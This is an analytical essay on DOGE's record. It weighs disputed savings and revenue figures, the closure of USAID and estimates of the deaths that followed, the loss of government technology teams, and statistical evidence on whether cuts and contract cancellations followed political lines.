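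The revenue forecasts are weaker evidence. Treasury officials predicted that tax revenue would fall by 10%, or more than $500 billion, by the filing deadline of April 15, 2025, according to Chatham House's *The false economy of DOGE* (2025). Other estimates ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $2 trillion over a decade. But GBH (2025) reported that total federal revenue as of March 31 was up 3% from the year before. That figure predates the filing deadline, so it does not refute the forecast, but it shows no sign of a collapse. In his review of DOGE's first year, Moynihan still cited the IRS's estimate of "hundreds of billions in lost revenue" without comparing it with later collections. The damage from missed audits would build up over years, so the return on enforcement is better evidence for his argument.

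He also says the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another target of the cuts, paid for itself. The bureau recovered roughly $20 billion over 14 years, but that money went to consumers. Closing it would hurt them, but it wouldn't widen the deficit the way weaker tax collection does.

The Social Security phone checks also did harm that does not appear in the budget. DOGE introduced them amid claims that 40% of calls to the agency were fraudulent. They found two probable frauds in 110,000 calls, or 0.0018%, and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The checks may also have deterred some fraud, but deterrence can hardly explain the gap between 40% and 0.0018%. In reporting that Moynihan cites, a former senior official said that employees knew the fraud wasn't there but were afraid of losing their jobs if they told DOGE so.

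The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated the direct cost of the staff cuts at $21.7 billion for January to July 2025, Gizmodo reported. Deferred resignations accounted for $14.8 billion, and about $6 billion went to some 100,000 other people who had been dismissed or were on long paid leave. Bloomberg Law and FedManager later reported a lower cost for deferred resignations, about $11 billion.

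The government would have paid most of this in salaries even if these people had kept working. Taxpayers lost up to eight months of their work. The cost also occurs only once, and payroll savings of about $40 billion a year would exceed the subcommittee's whole estimate in less than seven months if the posts stayed empty.

Some critics argue that DOGE cost more than it saved. The New York Times raised that possibility in April 2025, according to Ravitch (2025). It could prove true if tax revenue falls far enough or if the lost work is expensive to replace, but payments to idle staff alone don't establish it.

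### The defenders' reply

DOGE's sympathizers mostly accept that the savings were small. They argue first that DOGE had no power over the programs where most of the money goes. Boehm (2025) points out in *Why DOGE Mattered* that Trump refused to let it touch Social Security and Medicare, and Cato adds that only Congress can cut such programs. Cato also counts the smaller workforce as an achievement in itself, which Musk should "look more positively on", while Moynihan sees the same departures as the main damage.

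Boehm's second reply is that DOGE showed politicians they need not fear radical cuts. He points out that 13 state legislatures set up committees modeled on it and that Texas established its own efficiency office by law. This is evidence that the idea was popular with Republican politicians, but weaker evidence that large cuts are politically possible, because DOGE never attempted the cuts to pensions and health care that voters would feel most. Boehm himself says that its savings were paltry and that it failed to follow through.

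Neither reply justifies the $215 billion claim or Musk's earlier targets. The first supports Moynihan's arithmetic, since an organization that could not touch the largest programs could not have saved $2 trillion. But it weakens his inference that, because staff cuts save so little, savings must have been "incidental" to DOGE's purpose. People who sincerely wanted to save money but misunderstood the budget and had no authority over most of it could have produced the same result. Moynihan himself writes that Musk "seems to have genuinely thought the government was Twitter", a company where staff were a much larger share of costs.

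## Dismantled agencies and the charge of political control

Closing an agency does more damage than cutting a tenth of its staff, because an agency that still exists can recruit replacements. When an agency closes, its contracts end, the companies and charities that ran its programs lay off staff, its records go out of date, and nobody has the legal authority to act. A later government has to restore all of this before new staff can do much.

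Some of these losses can happen without closing an agency or cutting its staff. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis 2026) describes how Trump fired members of several boards whom the law let him remove only for cause. This left the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board with too few members to carry out key duties. Santi Ruiz, who edits a newsletter about how government works, complained in Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE* that DOGE had canceled long-running education studies that cost very little. The data missed in those years can't be collected later.

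### The end of USAID

USAID, the foreign aid agency, is the clearest example of a closure. Moynihan calls its elimination "the greatest moral atrocity of the Trump administration to date". The agency spent an average of about $18.8 billion a year on grants and contracts from 2017 to 2024, according to PubKGroup's *Majority of DOGE’s Savings Come from Elimination of USAID*.

Trump paused foreign aid on his first day in office. In February 2025, Musk boasted that DOGE had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper", according to The Fiscal Times. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* describes how DOGE's team fired staff, shut off computer access and took the sign off the building. The agency lost 97% of its staff within weeks, according to a Government Executive article summarized in PubKGroup's *Reforming the Federal Contracts and Grants System*. The State Department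 took over the surviving programs on July 1.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio had ordered some aid to continue, including aid to Ukraine and Syria and funding for PEPFAR, the US program against HIV abroad. Moynihan quotes a Washington Post account of how DOGE blocked these payments. Several times, USAID managers prepared packages of payments, and the agency's interim leaders approved them with White House support. Two DOGE staff members then vetoed the payments by ticking boxes in the payment system one at a time, apparently on orders from Musk or one of his lieutenants, and AIDS clinics closed in the meantime.

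If the Post's account is right, DOGE overrode the secretary of state on payments that the White House had backed. This would conflict with the usual claim by DOGE's defenders that it carried out the president's wishes.

Others in the administration helped DOGE close USAID. Ruiz points out in Statecraft that Peter Marocco, the agency's acting head, had attempted many of the same moves in Trump's first term, and that the White House budget office also took part. Ruiz has reservations about USAID, which inspectors had repeatedly found could not track its money in Afghanistan, and he thought a merger with the State Department might eventually produce a leaner and more accountable agency. He still called the closure "truly egregious", because DOGE had cut the most effective programs and forced out the chief economist, whose job was to make aid more efficient.

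The legality of closing USAID was still in dispute in 2026. The administration never asked Congress to repeal the laws behind the agency, which include the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. A federal judge in Maryland found in March 2025 that DOGE's role probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order ten days later. Former employees kept suing, and Musk and State Department officials must give depositions, according to AllSides. A victory for the employees would not by itself bring back the agency's contracts and partners.

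### How many people died

Moynihan wrote in early 2026 that the USAID cuts had already led to an estimated 600,000 deaths. He did not name the model behind the figure. The figure matches a running tally by Brooke Nichols, a mathematical modeler at Boston University, which had reached about 600,000 in November 2025.

Modelers estimate such deaths rather than counting them one by one. They estimate how many deaths each program used to prevent and how much of the program has stopped, then attribute the deaths it no longer prevents to the cuts. Nichols assumed that the State Department would fully sustain the programs it kept, so the tally is too low if those programs also shrank. It is too high if other donors or local governments filled more of the gap than the model allows for, or if the programs had prevented fewer deaths than the research suggests.

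The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof, quoted in The Fiscal Times, wrote that American aid used to save a life about once every ten seconds, or roughly 3.2 million lives a year. This allows a rough check on the figure of 600,000 deaths in eleven months. At Kristof's rate, that many deaths would mean that the cuts had stopped aid from saving about a fifth of the people it otherwise would have, which is believable for an agency that lost nearly all its staff. But his rate is also an estimate and may draw on some of the same research, so the check shows only that the two numbers are compatible.

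Musk denies the deaths, writing in mid-2026 that his critics "cannot cite a single name" of someone who had died. Kristof answered with several, including Achol Deng, an eight-year-old in South Sudan who was born with HIV. She lost her caseworker and her medicine, which cost 12 cents a day, and died of an infection. One such case refutes Musk's claim, but a list of names could not confirm a total of 600,000. That total depends on the model, and a toll in the hundreds of thousands is much better supported than any exact number.

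Moynihan has also cited an analysis in the journal Nature that projected up to 25 million people would eventually die if the funding was not restored or replaced. Later governments or other donors could therefore still prevent many of those deaths.

### The government's own technologists

DOGE closed or gutted 18F, the US Digital Service and the tax-filing tool Direct File, all of which came out of the civic technology movement. Moynihan had interviewed the movement's leaders before DOGE existed, and he argues that DOGE repeated mistakes they had already made and corrected.

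Civic technologists at first expected too much from openness. They hoped that a team could build a tool for one city and publish the code, and that other cities would adopt it. This mostly failed because officials needed tools that fit their own rules and systems, and people to maintain them. So the technologists took jobs inside government, where they found that good engineers had to learn the policy and win people over before they could solve problems that career staff had worked on for decades.

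Sahil Lavingia, the startup founder whom DOGE fired after he praised the government, shared that belief in openness. He published the code of the tools he built at the Department of Veterans Affairs, apparently unaware that 18F had pioneered open-source work in the federal government. He had also expected many staff to take the resignation offer, so that DOGE could "use software to plug holes", but he found colleagues who loved their jobs and stayed. He complained mainly about too many meetings and too few decisions.

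One of Lavingia's tools used OpenAI's models to check whether an agency's communications mentioned chief diversity officers, pronouns or partnerships with the World Health Organization. It tested compliance with the president's orders and did nothing to improve services for veterans. The tool is a small piece of evidence for Moynihan's claim about political control, and Lavingia is one of the DOGE engineers Moynihan respects most.

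Moynihan thinks DOGE and the civic technologists agreed that government has too many constraints. But the technologists wrote guides to working within the rules, while DOGE ignored rules such as the Privacy Act of 1974. He says the Digital Service would never have tried to choose the acting head of the IRS, as Musk did.

Sam Corcos gives a more favorable account of DOGE in The American Mind's *What the Hell Happened to DOGE?* Corcos is a technology executive who joined the government through DOGE and became the Treasury's chief information officer. He says that work which used to take years now takes days or weeks, and that friends from the Obama administration envy what he can do. He credits a fellow DOGE recruit with the health department's release of data on $1.1 trillion of Medicaid claims, which outsiders now search for fraud. But he also says that DOGE's recruits had to learn how to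 read statutes, work with Congress and build trust with career staff. Moynihan drew a very similar lesson from the civic technologists, and 18F could have taught it to DOGE's recruits in January 2025.

The government is now trying to replace some of what it lost. About 19,500 data, technology and telecommunications employees left in a single year, according to AllSides. *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that the head of OPM wants to hire more people like "Big Balls", the nickname of a young DOGE engineer. It adds that DOGE's permanent office still formally exists but seems inactive, and that many of the projects on its website began at the Digital Service under Biden. *The Department of Now* (Moynihan, 2026) proposes a new department that would build digital services, oversee important contracts and answer to Congress.

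### The evidence for political control

Moynihan infers that DOGE was "a political control project" mainly from what it cut and what it spared. The savings were small, the cuts fell on agencies that liberals value, and immigration enforcement grew. DOGE also delayed major contract cuts in Wisconsin until after a state Supreme Court election in which Musk had campaigned.

In *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system*, Moynihan also argues that political favors influence which offices DOGE closes. He cites a CNN report that Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, persuaded DOGE to keep Social Security, health and weather offices open in his district. Steven Horsford, a Democrat from Nevada, was not told that DOGE planned to close a Social Security office in his own district. Under this system, Republicans may save a local office by staying quiet and risk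 losing access if they object publicly. Power therefore moves from Congress to the president, even if Republican voters also get fewer services.

DOGE's method of control was also new. In an article reprinted in The Jackpot's *Big Balls Was Just the Beginning*, Moynihan explains that DOGE went straight to the systems that hold data, pay staff and issue contracts. Whoever controls those systems can stop a salary or a grant without persuading the officials in charge of it, as with the blocked USAID payments.

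The best-known statistical evidence comes from Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica. In February 2025, he compared agencies that had faced DOGE layoffs with those that had not, using ideology scores from an earlier survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The scores run from -2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative). Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* repeated the analysis on a slightly updated list of 118 agencies.

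| Factor | Change in the chance of layoffs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One point more conservative | -21 percentage points | 3.9 points |
| Budget twice as large | +3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Staff twice as large | +1.4 points (not significant) | 2.0 points |

Bonica estimated the effect of ideology at 23 points. That effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance, although the three factors together explain only about 27% of the variation. Agencies with big budgets were at slightly higher risk, which is also consistent with a search for savings.

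A real efficiency drive need not have hit liberal and conservative agencies evenly, though Bonica argued that it would have. Agencies count as liberal largely because they regulate business or redistribute money, and as conservative because they handle defense or help business. A president who wanted less regulation and a strong military would produce the same pattern of layoffs without caring how anyone in the agencies voted. The analysis also counts an agency that lost 15 people the same as USAID. Moynihan himself called the result preliminary because more layoffs were coming.

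*The Executive Unbound*, a paper by Luca Bellodi of Stanford and Kyuwon Lee of the University of Southern California, matches federal procurement data with DOGE's list of canceled contracts. Firms that gave money to Republicans were less likely to lose contracts, and firms that gave to Democrats were more likely to. Cancellations were also rarer in Republican-held districts and at conservative agencies. Lee lists the paper as under review. Moynihan quotes the direction of these effects but not their size.

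This result is harder to explain as ordinary policy, because a firm's donations have nothing to do with whether its contract is wasteful. Policy could still explain it, since aid contractors and diversity trainers probably give more to Democrats than weapons makers do, and Trump opposed their work regardless of their donations. The result is strong evidence of favoritism only if it holds among firms doing similar work for the same agency.

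Comparisons of districts are weaker evidence of political bias. NOTUS's *DOGE’s Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* found that only about 12% of the canceled contracts for work in the United States were in Republican districts. But about half of all cancellations were USAID contracts, mostly in or near Washington, a heavily Democratic area. Leaving those out would raise the Republican share to perhaps a quarter. Bloomberg Law's *Canceled Federal Contract Work Falls Mostly on Blue Districts* (2025) put the Republican share at $3.6 billion of $21.1 billion, or 17%. Neither number is proof of bias unless it is compared with the share of contract work Republican districts had before the cuts.

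### The charge of state capture

Moynihan's other charge is state capture, meaning that private interests gained control of government decisions affecting their own businesses. This is separate from the charge of political control, because a president could take control of the bureaucracy without letting investors influence it, and investors could win favors even if no officials were purged.

Moynihan made this prediction in January 2025, before DOGE had cut anything. He relied on an interview with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was involved in DOGE without an official post. Explaining his support for Trump, Andreessen said the Biden administration had run a "terror campaign to try to kill crypto" and was preparing to do the same to AI. Moynihan also noted that the government spends about $759 billion a year on contracts, more than twice its civilian payroll. Technology companies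 therefore had more to gain from winning contracts than taxpayers had from cutting staff.

A year later, Moynihan judged that the technology investors had mostly got what they wanted. Trump created a strategic Bitcoin reserve, his administration dropped most enforcement cases against crypto companies, and Congress passed a law the industry favored. Trump also revoked Biden's AI rules and moved to block state regulation of AI. Scott Kupor, a former employee of Andreessen's firm, now runs OPM, and an ally of Musk heads NASA, which buys rockets from Musk's company SpaceX.

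Moynihan concedes that DOGE did not cause all of this and that much about its inner workings remains unknown. Most of his examples needed only a friendly president. Trump could have signed the same orders on crypto and AI without DOGE. Moynihan suggests that DOGE helped by making officials afraid to object, which is plausible but hard to test.

More direct evidence would be DOGE decisions that helped its leaders' own companies. NOTUS found that several competitors of Musk's businesses, including Comcast, Verizon and the self-driving company Aurora, lost federal contracts. But with thousands of cancellations, some were bound to hit competitors by chance. The relationship between Musk and Trump also fits the theory badly, and Moynihan himself asks which of them was capturing the other. When they fell out in 2025, Trump threatened Musk's government contracts, and Musk deleted his attacks and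 went back to supporting Republicans.

### Policy, ignorance or control

Many conservatives accept that DOGE was about control and see nothing wrong with it. *The Eruption of Mount Elon*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes Musk's team as acting on the president's orders to bring the government under control, agency by agency. *The blessings and bumbles of DOGE*, in the Washington Examiner, calls the bureaucracy an "unaccountable leviathan". Corcos told The American Mind that "the real deep state is the career civil service staff", because nothing happens without them. On this view, voters chose Trump, and officials who obstruct him are the ones taking power they were never given.

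The legal version of this view is the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president all executive power. Lewis explains that strong versions treat laws protecting agencies or civil servants from the president as unconstitutional. The suspicion about officials' politics also has some basis. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *What I think DOGE is really up to*, cites research that Democrats made up about half of the federal workforce from 1997 to 2019, against 41% of the population. But the gap is modest, and party registration does not show that anyone obstructed a president.

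An elected president may try to shrink programs he opposes, but voters also elected the Congress that created them. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said that DOGE gave "cover" to colleagues who wanted cuts that Congress had failed to make, Fortune (2025) reported. He was openly describing a way around the legislature. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *DOGE cancellation theatrics change nothing in the regulatory power game* replies that many of DOGE's critics had accepted Biden's unilateral actions, such as student loan cancellation. Those critics may be inconsistent, but that doesn't make closing USAID lawful.

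Incompetence explains some of the evidence better than a plan for political control does. A president seeking control would have little reason to fire the people who look after nuclear weapons. In Statecraft, Ruiz describes a similar mistake at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. DOGE fired about 15 of its roughly 500 staff, including some of those best placed to keep advanced AI chips from China. Ruiz thinks Musk's heavy use of social media led him to see fraud and enemies where the real problems were bad incentives and too many rules. DOGE also pushed its staff toward projects whose results could be counted in jobs or dollars cut, regardless of what the jobs were.

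Yet Ruiz, writing in early March 2025 with what he called low to medium confidence, also thought that one of DOGE's goals was to "destroy internal enemies". He noted that the layoffs fell disproportionately on agencies with a left-wing reputation. He liked other parts of the project, including its recruitment of Airbnb cofounder Joe Gebbia, its work on tax data systems and its cuts to politically aligned nonprofits. He was not ready to say whether DOGE would do more good than harm.

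His most useful correction is about who was responsible for which actions. Much of what critics blame on DOGE would probably have happened without Musk. Vought, the budget director, was behind the attempt to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the idea of refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. Conservatives had wanted to abolish the Education Department for decades.

Political control describes the administration better than it describes DOGE alone. Lewis cites measures that had little to do with Musk's team. Trump revived a job category that could strip protection from about 50,000 employees in policy-related posts, and created another for new political appointees. His administration asked job applicants to write about their favorite Trump executive order. These measures save no money, and their purpose is to make officials more responsive to the president. DOGE's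 motives were more mixed, but its firings and its hold on payment systems served the same purpose.

Even sympathetic conservatives were disappointed by how DOGE went about its work. The Washington Examiner's *What did DOGE accomplish?* says DOGE may be remembered as "one of the largest flops in recent political history", though the article praises a former DOGE engineer for exposing public funding of nonprofits. Reason's *A Dirge for DOGE* (2025) regrets DOGE's end but admits it achieved little. The Washington Examiner's *What DOGE’s failure says about Trump’s second term* supports DOGE's aims but objects to the "arrogant and indiscriminate glee" with which it fired people and canceled contracts.

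Moynihan accuses DOGE of both political targeting and indiscriminate cuts. The two complaints are compatible because DOGE was selective about which agencies to cut deeply, but made little effort within them to tell good employees from bad ones.
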